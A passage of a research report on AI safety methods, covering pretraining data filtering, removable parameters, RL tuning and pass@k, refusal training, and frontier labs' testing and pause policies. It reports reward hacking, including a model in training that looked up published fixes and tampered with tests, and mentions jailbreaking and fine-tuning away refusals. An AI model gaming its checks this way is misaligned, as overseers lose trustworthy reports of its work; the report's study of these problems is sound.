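The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as Rathi and Radford trained larger ones. This is encouraging, but their largest model is hundreds of times smaller than MAI-Thinking-1. There is also reason to expect the opposite trend, because research on deliberately poisoned data found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. The high cut-off in the invented example missed 118 hazardous documents per million. The same filter would leave about 48,000 in a collection of 410 million documents,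 the size of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining set.

Results also vary on how durable filtering is. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that actively pushes a model away from medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering was fairly easy to reverse in models of protein sequences. That result may not carry over to models trained on prose, but it shows that filtering does not always last.

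### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be removed

A filter has to label the data correctly, and it leaves the developer with only one version of the model. A newer method lets the model learn the hazardous material but tries to store it in parameters that the developer can delete afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, did this as follows:

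1. Before training, they reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trained on text labelled as belonging to that subject, they let it update only the reserved parameters.
3. On some text labelled as safe, they switched the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
4. On all other text, they trained the whole network normally.
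5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

Confining a subject to reserved parameters can work even when some labels are missing. Once those parameters specialise in the subject, unlabelled text about it mostly changes them. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run they left about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish.

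They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, their model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. The method slowed general learning by the equivalent of about 5 to 6 per cent of training compute. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of an unfiltered model. A model trained with a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed the same amount. A model treated with a standard unlearning method after training needed only 13 million. Compared with strict filtering, the new method kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects and was less affected by mislabelled text.

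In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, adding separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer could switch on the virology module for approved researchers and leave it off for everyone else. Training one modular model took a fifth as much compute as training five differently filtered ones. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of filtering.

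The modules had their clearest advantage over filtering when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data. On the removed subjects, the modular model did as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85 per cent of the way through. Even at 60 per cent, the modular model was far from ignorant of these subjects, although some of its performance reflects general skill with language rather than knowledge of virology. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive post-training, and they expect that leading developers may not want the extra complexity.

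### Which released models are said to have been filtered

The clearest case is OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. OpenAI says in the model card, quoted by Fortune (2025), that it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that OpenAI had hinted at similar filtering for GPT-4o, but that the large companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

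OpenAI tested whether filtering biology data out of gpt-oss's training made the model less capable in biology, and found no clear effect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. The two score similarly on general tests, so OpenAI expected o4-mini to do better on biology. After OpenAI trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. OpenAI concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and added that attackers might not quickly gain much by training the model on the missing biology text.

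This test was weaker than Chen's and O'Brien's, because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways. A fair test would need a second gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data, which would be expensive. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that the larger model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology after fine-tuning designed to make it as dangerous as possible. Because that result covers only the finished model, it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

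Other developers give even less detail. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering harmful content, including Anthropic in its Claude Opus 4 system card and Google in its Gemma 3 report. None had said precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards still often omit the amount of data filtered.

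Meta says the protections for Muse Spark, released in April 2026, start with filtering the training data. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judges the remaining risks acceptable, but that verdict covers the model as deployed in Meta's own assistant, with all its safeguards. Some safety filters don't target weapons knowledge. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the filters for the Beam model removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and its developer has left detection tailored to individual harms for later.

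Several developers say they filter hazardous text out of their training data, but outsiders can't tell how well the filtering works in any leading commercial model.

### Skills that filtering may not remove

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is in a recognisable body of text. Hacking knowledge is harder to separate because a program that finds flaws to fix them looks much like one that finds flaws to exploit them, and both tasks mostly require an understanding of networks, operating systems and code. *Open Technical Problems* lists this overlap between attack and defence in cybersecurity as an unsolved problem for filtering.

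Roland and colleagues did separate cybersecurity from other subjects in their experiment, which is a partial reply. But their cybersecurity data were research papers, they left ordinary code in the main model, and they measured how well the model predicted text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that removing the module would stop a model from breaking into a computer. They also warn that there may be no method that can cleanly separate two abilities that overlap heavily. Developers are unlikely to stop training on ordinary code, so they will have to rely mainly on later controls to prevent hacking.

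A capable model might also work out what a filter removed. General biology partly implies facts about a pathogen, and nobody knows how well a much larger model could fill such gaps. *Open Technical Problems* also lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. The experiments on medicine and biology suggest that small models do not fill the gaps easily, but this may not hold for models that reason at length.

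A model with a search tool can also look the information up, as the tests with supplied abstracts suggest. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the text, the user could find it without the model. This is convincing for simple facts, but less so when the user needs help to understand a technical paper or combine several. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a company running a closed model could use this ability to its advantage by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

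Withholding information also raises a political problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, observes that the same tools can remove historical events or viewpoints. Anyone who alters widely used public data could also affect models whose developers don't know about the change. Publishing what a filter targets and how much it removes would make such misuse easier to spot, although a full list of hazardous documents would itself be dangerous.

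### Shaping behaviour during pretraining

Some developers and researchers use pretraining data to affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Li and colleagues argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that removing bad examples may make later correction harder. As *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) summarises their view, a model that has read toxic text represents toxicity better internally, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues studied the filtering of harmful and toxic text, using models of under 2 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues report that in both studies, after safety fine-tuning, the filtered models were sometimes easier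 to trick with certain prompts than unfiltered ones. They also tested Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not consistently protect them against further fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that fits both sets of results. A tendency such as rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise facts, so a model can develop it from almost any text. But knowing how to alter a particular virus depends on a small number of documents, which a filter can remove. Rathi and Radford's results lend the hypothesis some support. After refusal training, their models with little medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did.

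Developers can also keep harmful text and label it. In conditional training, they put a quality marker in front of each document and later use the marker for good text to steer the model's answers. Chen and colleagues object that the model still learns the harmful material, so a user may be able to get the model to produce it.

Another proposal is to filter what models read about AI itself. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work, since a model might learn both the methods and the inclination to use them. O'Brien has described early work on how much discussion of AI safety popular pretraining datasets contain. The aim is to train models without it and see how their behaviour changes. The filtered text would include accounts of the tests and controls that developers use on their own models.

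Removable parameters may also be useful for removing unintended behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies them to reinforcement learning in models of 135 million and 8 billion parameters. When a detector flags an attempt as unintended behaviour, the algorithm leaves the main parameters unchanged and doubles the update to a removable set, which changes where the model stores what it learns. Developers set a data filter before training begins, but this method responds to what the model does during training.

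## What does tuning after pretraining add, and what does it leave in place?

Tuning after pretraining can raise the share of competition problems a model solves from about one in six to more than three in four. Researchers disagree about whether tuning creates new ability or makes existing ability reliable, and the 2026 evidence suggests it does both to some extent. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests seems to leave most of its knowledge in place.

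### What each method rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek used all the main tuning methods on one family of models and published the results of each stage in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning on example answers trains a model to imitate them, so it picks up the habits of whoever wrote them. DeepSeek warns that human-written solutions often leave out the steps where a person reflects on or checks the work, so a model that copies them may not learn to do either.

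Reinforcement learning from human preferences rewards answers that people are likely to prefer:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A judge picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard version, a lead of d points stands for a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d) that the judge prefers that answer, so a lead of 1 point means 73 per cent.
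4. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.
5. A penalty discourages the main model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

The judge can be another model. DeepSeek had its earlier V3 model compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear verdict. It trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. A reward model only approximates the judge, and after long training the main model may exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL run.

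RL on tasks that a program can check rewards a correct result, however the model reached it. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question 16 times and gives every answer an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

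Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

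### What DeepSeek's models gained

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to its base model, without any example answers, and called the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives an earlier figure of 71.0 per cent.) The model also began to write much longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of this during tuning.

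DeepSeek says the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. The model had therefore probably been trained on many worked solutions, and could already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

Many people believe that pretraining supplies ability and tuning only shapes behaviour. Pachocki holds a version of this view, describing later methods as mostly harnessing what pretraining produces. DeepSeek's next model, R1, gives the view some support. DeepSeek trained it by alternating fine-tuning and RL, and added preference rewards only in the last stage.

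| Score (%) | R1-Zero | R1 before its last stage | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Answers that a judge model prefers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The last stage raised the preference score by 25 points and the mathematics score by less than 2. The mathematics gain was small partly because earlier stages had already included a lot of RL on mathematics. But R1-Zero's mathematics score rose by 62 points, which is hard to describe as a change in style. Whether that gain counts as new ability depends on how well the base model could have done with more attempts.

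### Why the number of attempts matters

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all failures. With 100 attempts and 5 correct, pass@1 is 1 − 95/100, or 5 per cent. Pass@10 is 1 − C(95, 10)/C(100, 10) = 1 − 0.584, or about 42 per cent.

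In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves each problem in 5 of 100 attempts before RL. After RL, it solves the first in 60 of 100 attempts and never solves the second.

| Average over both problems | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 5% | 42% | 97% |
| After RL | 30% | 50% | 50% |

RL makes the model six times better on a single attempt. But with 13 or more attempts, the base model scores higher, because it can occasionally solve both problems. If RL had mainly taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, the trained model would keep its lead when given many attempts.

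### Does RL go beyond the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. They tested base models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and ran similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one RL run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

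A model can reach the right number by luck if it makes enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. The base model had occasionally solved 25 of the hardest problems in one set, and it had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The results were similar in programming, where luck is also a poor explanation because code has to pass every test.

Several of the mathematics models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which had called their improvement "a genuine enhancement" and denied that RL was merely reranking answers. Both papers can be right about the scores they measured, because RL can greatly raise a model's score on the first attempt and still lower its score when it gets 256 attempts.

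The main reply was ProRL (2025), an NVIDIA project that ran RL for much longer on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and took steps to keep its answers varied. According to *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), ProRL argues that the crossing appears only in subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that RL can add a lot elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues then tested ProRL's released models, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and its base model both solved 2,388 at least once. The ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never did, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which gives ProRL's position some support, but losses outnumbered gains in those subjects too. Some co-authors work at NVIDIA, so the test was not independent, although its result was mostly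 unfavourable to ProRL.

The same tests show that RL can be useful even when it doesn't enable a model to solve new problems. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the ProRL model succeeded on its first attempt 96 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for the base model. With 2,048 attempts at each puzzle, both models solved them all.

Whether a model is recorded as never solving a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 23 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, and a 98 per cent chance in 4,096. So no amount of sampling can show that a base model lacks an ability altogether.

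### Evidence from larger and better controlled experiments

The experiments above used small models, and larger ones may behave differently. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to a base model with 1 trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in the run and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The researchers conclude that RL first discovers solutions the model had not shown before, then makes them reliable. They still describe pretrained knowledge as a "rigid upper bound", because RL cannot supply a mathematical concept that was missing from the pretraining data. Such a limit is plausible, but the pass@1024 curve doesn't establish it.

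Averages can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that this happens because the model relies on features it learned in pretraining, so RL improves performance on easy problems most, and the model tends to forget easy problems when it learns hard ones.

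In a small study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and success within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They see this as proof that the knowledge was already there, but by Yue and colleagues' measure, the rise at 256 attempts would count as a slight expansion of the model's abilities. Bangera and Gupta's stronger evidence is that the model's internal ability to recognise reasoning mistakes hardly changed across 13 checkpoints.

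Experiments with artificial tasks avoid some of this ambiguity because researchers know exactly what pretraining covered. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were difficult but within reach. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more dramatic gain in a 4-billion-parameter model on an artificial programming task. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and for about 450 steps under 1 per cent of programs passed every test. They then rewarded only complete success, and the final model's pass@k was nearly 100 points above the original's.

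*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reconciles many of these findings by proposing that RL improves simple skills and combines them into longer solutions that the base model never produced. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right 30 per cent of the time completes all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If RL raises the rate to 90 per cent per step, the model succeeds about once in three attempts. The base model was already capable of every step, but the complete solution would almost never have appeared in a test.

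Tuning can do more than shape behaviour. Pretraining strongly affects what RL can achieve, but RL can make a model do things it almost never did before. Fine-tuning can also bring in ability from outside. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) beat its base model at every number of attempts they plotted. Wu and colleagues compared RL and fine-tuning on the same model and data. With one attempt per problem, RL scored 41 per cent on the Minerva benchmark and fine-tuning scored 36 per cent. With 256 attempts, RL scored 55 per cent and fine-tuning 67 per cent.

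How much this matters for safety depends on the task. Someone following a model's instructions for a biological procedure can't try thousands of versions, so an improvement in pass@1 increases the danger even if the base model could already sometimes produce the answer. In hacking, a program can often check whether an attempt worked, so an attacker may be able to use a model that succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts.

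### How developers raise the difficulty

If every attempt at a task fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that the model's parameters then stay unchanged throughout training. Tasks the model always solves don't help it learn either, so developers try in several ways to keep tasks near the limit of its current ability.

Microsoft AI selects training problems by how often its model solves them. The model first writes 16 answers to each problem, and Microsoft drops the problem if fewer than 5 per cent or more than 80 per cent are correct. For the remaining problems, the model continues until it has written 128 answers, and Microsoft trains on a problem only if between 10 and 80 per cent of them are correct. As the model improves, easy problems drop out and harder ones come within range.

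Microsoft raised the limit on answer length during training from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000, doubling it each time. Tang and colleagues raised theirs from 4,000 to 64,000, doubling it every 800 training steps. They also used easier problems for the first 2,800 steps, then harder ones.

In a separate RL run, Microsoft's model worked on real software projects inside sealed containers, where it could edit files and run commands. Microsoft drew 265,617 working tasks from 102 million proposed code changes in public projects. Other tasks, such as managing an inventory or booking travel, often gave the model more than 50 tools to choose from.

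Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tie problem difficulty to the model's ability most closely. Before each of three rounds, they gave the model up to 256 attempts at every problem and sorted the problems into five levels. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems that it could barely solve or just failed to solve, then used the new measurements to choose which levels to use for the RL run. On average, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base model's, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The stronger model's solutions may account for part of this gain.

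### Is this supervised escalation?

Of the ordinary training practices covered so far, these RL runs come closest to staged and supervised training. Developers measure the model's ability repeatedly and use the results to decide what comes next, whereas a pretraining schedule changes the data after a planned number of tokens, whatever the model can do by then.

But almost all the reasons they give are about efficiency. Microsoft filters problems by success rate because the model learns little from those it nearly always solves or nearly always fails. It raises the length cap gradually because long answers take a lot of compute while the model is still weak. Tang and colleagues say that too many easy problems waste compute. Under these schedules, a higher score leads to harder tasks and never stops the training.

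Microsoft trained three specialist models so that teams could work in parallel: one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their outputs and finished with a light RL run. Its account doesn't describe any condition the model had to meet before it was given tools, or any safety result the tool-using model had to achieve before its training could continue.

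People supervised that run in other ways. A language model reviewed the attempts, and staff examined the ones it flagged. They found the model being trained searching the internet for published solutions, looking through a project's history for the fix, and tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted network access, removed later changes from the project histories, and restored altered test files before grading. These measures mainly kept the model from being rewarded for cheating, although Microsoft also cites safety as a reason for controlling network access.

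A developer could use the same measurements to set a gate, meaning a level of skill at which training must stop. If the training tasks include finding flaws in software, the success rate on them indicates the model's skill throughout training, without separate tests. The published schedules include no such gate. OpenAI has held back RL runs for safety reasons, as a later section describes, so a gate at this stage is at least possible.

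### What refusal training leaves in place

Safety training rewards a model for what it writes. DeepSeek uses a reward model to score whether each response is safe, and reinforcement learning (RL) then makes safe responses more likely. This process doesn't reward the model for forgetting, and the penalty for drifting from the reference copy discourages large changes. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* finds that a model's internal representations stay largely the same during RL on reasoning tasks. If the same is true of safety training, the model keeps its knowledge and learns when to withhold it.

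Researchers can test this by training a protected model further and seeing how quickly its dangerous knowledge returns. The clearest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, in which further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models no threat-related biology. The knowledge must therefore still have been present in the circuit-broken model.

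Shilov and colleagues found a similar result: biology knowledge returned much sooner after a standard unlearning method than after strict filtering. Unlearning and circuit breaking are more ambitious than refusal training because they are meant to make the knowledge unusable.

In a test, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. The model then did about as well on biology as expected, so learning to refuse had probably not removed much of its knowledge. DeepSeek acknowledges that its own model is also vulnerable to such retraining, and warns that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its safety protections.

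### The limits of correcting a model later

Correction after pretraining works much better for behaviour than for knowledge. Correcting behaviour may be enough to prevent misuse by ordinary customers if the company keeps the model's parameters private, because it can also monitor use and block suspicious requests. DeepSeek rates R1's own safety as moderate and says that an external risk control system improves it considerably. Anyone who downloads R1 can run it without that system, and a thief who copied a closed model could run it without the company's safeguards.

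RL on reasoning tasks also makes the remaining knowledge more useful. DeepSeek notes that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, and that its stronger reasoning makes the resulting plans more practical. Data filtering can't prevent this, because developers want their models to reason well. Developers who rely on correcting a model after pretraining therefore have to deal with abilities that grow while they are adding safeguards.

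Developers may get some warning of RL's effects by testing a model beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies RL to early pretraining checkpoints and finds that those with a higher pass@k before RL generally have a higher pass@k afterwards. A developer could therefore give a base model hundreds of attempts at dangerous tasks before a large RL run, and treat even rare successes as a sign of what RL might make reliable. But this test would miss some cases. In the *RL Grokking Recipe* experiment, a test after 400 steps would have found almost no successes, although the model later mastered the task.

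## Which rules call for testing a model while it is still being trained?

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to test models during training each time computing power had grown by a set multiple. Anthropic has since dropped that schedule, along with its pledge to pause, and OpenAI now ties most of its testing to deployment. The European Union's code of practice calls for lighter tests during development, but companies choose when to run them. The laws in California and New York mainly require companies to publish safety plans and follow them.

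### Tests at fixed multiples of compute

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required testing a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training. It also required a test every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without further pretraining. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold rise in effective compute or major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for a test after every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

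Effective compute adjusts the amount of computation for better algorithms and data:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency gain

If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, the gain is 2 and each operation counts double.

Suppose the last tested model was trained with 1 × 10^26 effective operations and a new run ends at 1 × 10^27. With no efficiency gain, a fourfold rule requires one test during the run, at 4 × 10^26, because the next would come at 16 × 10^26, after the run ends. A twofold rule requires three tests, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^26.

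If the developer has also found a twofold algorithmic gain, it can reach the same endpoint with 5 × 10^26 actual operations, and each test comes after half as many actual operations as before. If it still spends the full 10 × 10^26, the run ends at 20 × 10^26 effective operations and more tests are due.

| Rule | No gain | Twofold gain, same endpoint | Twofold gain, same spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
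| Twofold | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Fourfold | 4 | 2 | 2, 8 |
| Sixfold | 6 | 3 | 3 |

(Actual operations at each test during the run, in units of 10^26.)

A developer that counted only actual operations would run its first fourfold test at 4 × 10^26. By then the model would be at 8 × 10^26 effective operations, eight times the level of the last tested model. So the rule depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress, which outsiders can rarely check.

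Even with a correct estimate, the fourfold rule leaves the last 60 per cent of the original run without a test, and the twofold rule leaves the last 20 per cent without one.

### How quickly can an ability appear?

Long gaps between tests matter less if abilities grow gradually. Loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, but success at a long task can rise much faster.

Imagine a hacking task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. The last tested model fails each step 20 per cent of the time, and this failure rate halves with every fourfold rise in compute.

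| Effective compute | Failure rate per step | Completes all 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 10^26 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 14% | 4.7% |
| 4 × 10^26 | 10% | 12% |
| 8 × 10^26 | 7.1% | 23% |
| 10 × 10^26 | 6.3% | 27% |

The failure rate falls by about two-thirds over the run, while the success rate on the whole task rises more than twentyfold. If the developer considers a 20 per cent success rate dangerous, the model crosses that level at about 6.7 × 10^26. Under the fourfold rule, the developer measures 12 per cent at 4 × 10^26 and doesn't test again until the end of the run. Under the twofold rule, the developer detects the change at 8 × 10^26, after the model has passed 20 per cent.

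*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, reports similar jumps on tasks where small models scored about as well as guessing and larger ones did much better. For example, GPT-3 models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10^22 operations scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply above that level. Most of these comparisons are between separate models of different sizes, so they don't show how fast an ability appears within a single training run.

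Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. They found that over 92 per cent of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, performance improved smoothly. The sudden rise in the hacking example likewise comes from requiring all 20 steps to succeed.

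The reply suggests that a developer who measures single steps may see a dangerous ability coming. But an attacker needs the whole attack to work, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Smooth progress on the steps also gives little warning if nobody knows which steps to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale."

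Anthropic's 2023 policy added a safety buffer to cover the gap between tests. Its warning level was meant to be low enough that a model at that level would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Since tests came at every fourfold rise in effective compute, a model just below the warning level at one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next.

In the hacking example, a sixfold buffer puts the warning level at about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, where the model completes only 1.5 per cent of its attempts. The developer would stop the run in time, after the test at 4 × 10^26. But the last tested model already scored 1.2 per cent, and telling these two scores apart would probably take thousands of attempts. The developer would also have to know the shape of the curve in advance.

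In a log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says it did not explicitly design its 2024 tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. It removed the specific buffer from the policy in October 2024.

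### Why a test during training can give too low a reading

Testing a half-trained checkpoint, even after a quick fine-tune, can understate what the model will be able to do after later training. Olmo 3 improved during mid-training, for example, and R1-Zero improved during RL. A rule based only on compute can miss such gains because they can come from little extra training. Mid-training added less than 4 per cent to the number of tokens that Olmo 3 32B had trained on.

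Even tests on more finished models can be incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating the models was low.

Thorough testing takes time, so it is hard to do often. Anthropic completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had improved the evaluations. In October 2024, it kept the fourfold interval but extended the time limit to six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its list of past changes that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

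OpenAI moved towards more frequent testing for a related reason. When it introduced the current Preparedness Framework, it said it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", so it planned to use scalable evaluations, which it can repeat easily.

These two positions are compatible. A developer could run a quick automated test at every checkpoint and do a full evaluation whenever the score approaches a warning level. This works only if the automated test is good enough to show when a full evaluation is needed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. On that view, a low score partway through training is weak grounds for continuing without another test.

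### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures. Until February 2026, under the 2024 and 2025 versions, Anthropic promised to halt a pretraining run if the model had become as capable as one that already required stronger security than the company had in place.

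Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a complete rewrite, removed the unconditional pledge to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. The strictest security measures became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections may set the pace. A careful developer that paused could also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. This argument is strongest when the company's rivals are close behind and unlikely to pause. But it also makes a company's restraint depend on its competitors, and the old pledge was valuable partly because it did not depend on them.

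The latest available version, 3.4 from July 2026, requires delaying development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
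- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The first situation may rarely arise. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes leading US companies as often only a few months apart. The second situation requires good evidence about every relevant competitor. If some competitors have strong protections and others don't, neither rule requires a delay. Anthropic says it remains free to pause at any time, and it voluntarily postponed its next pretraining run in November 2026, as the next section describes.

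The current policy also sets no testing interval based on compute. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering publicly deployed models and some internal ones. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses certain kinds of risk significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Apart from the conditional delays, these duties mostly begin when people start using the model. Anthropic may still test models during training, but the policy no longer limits how far a run can go between tests.

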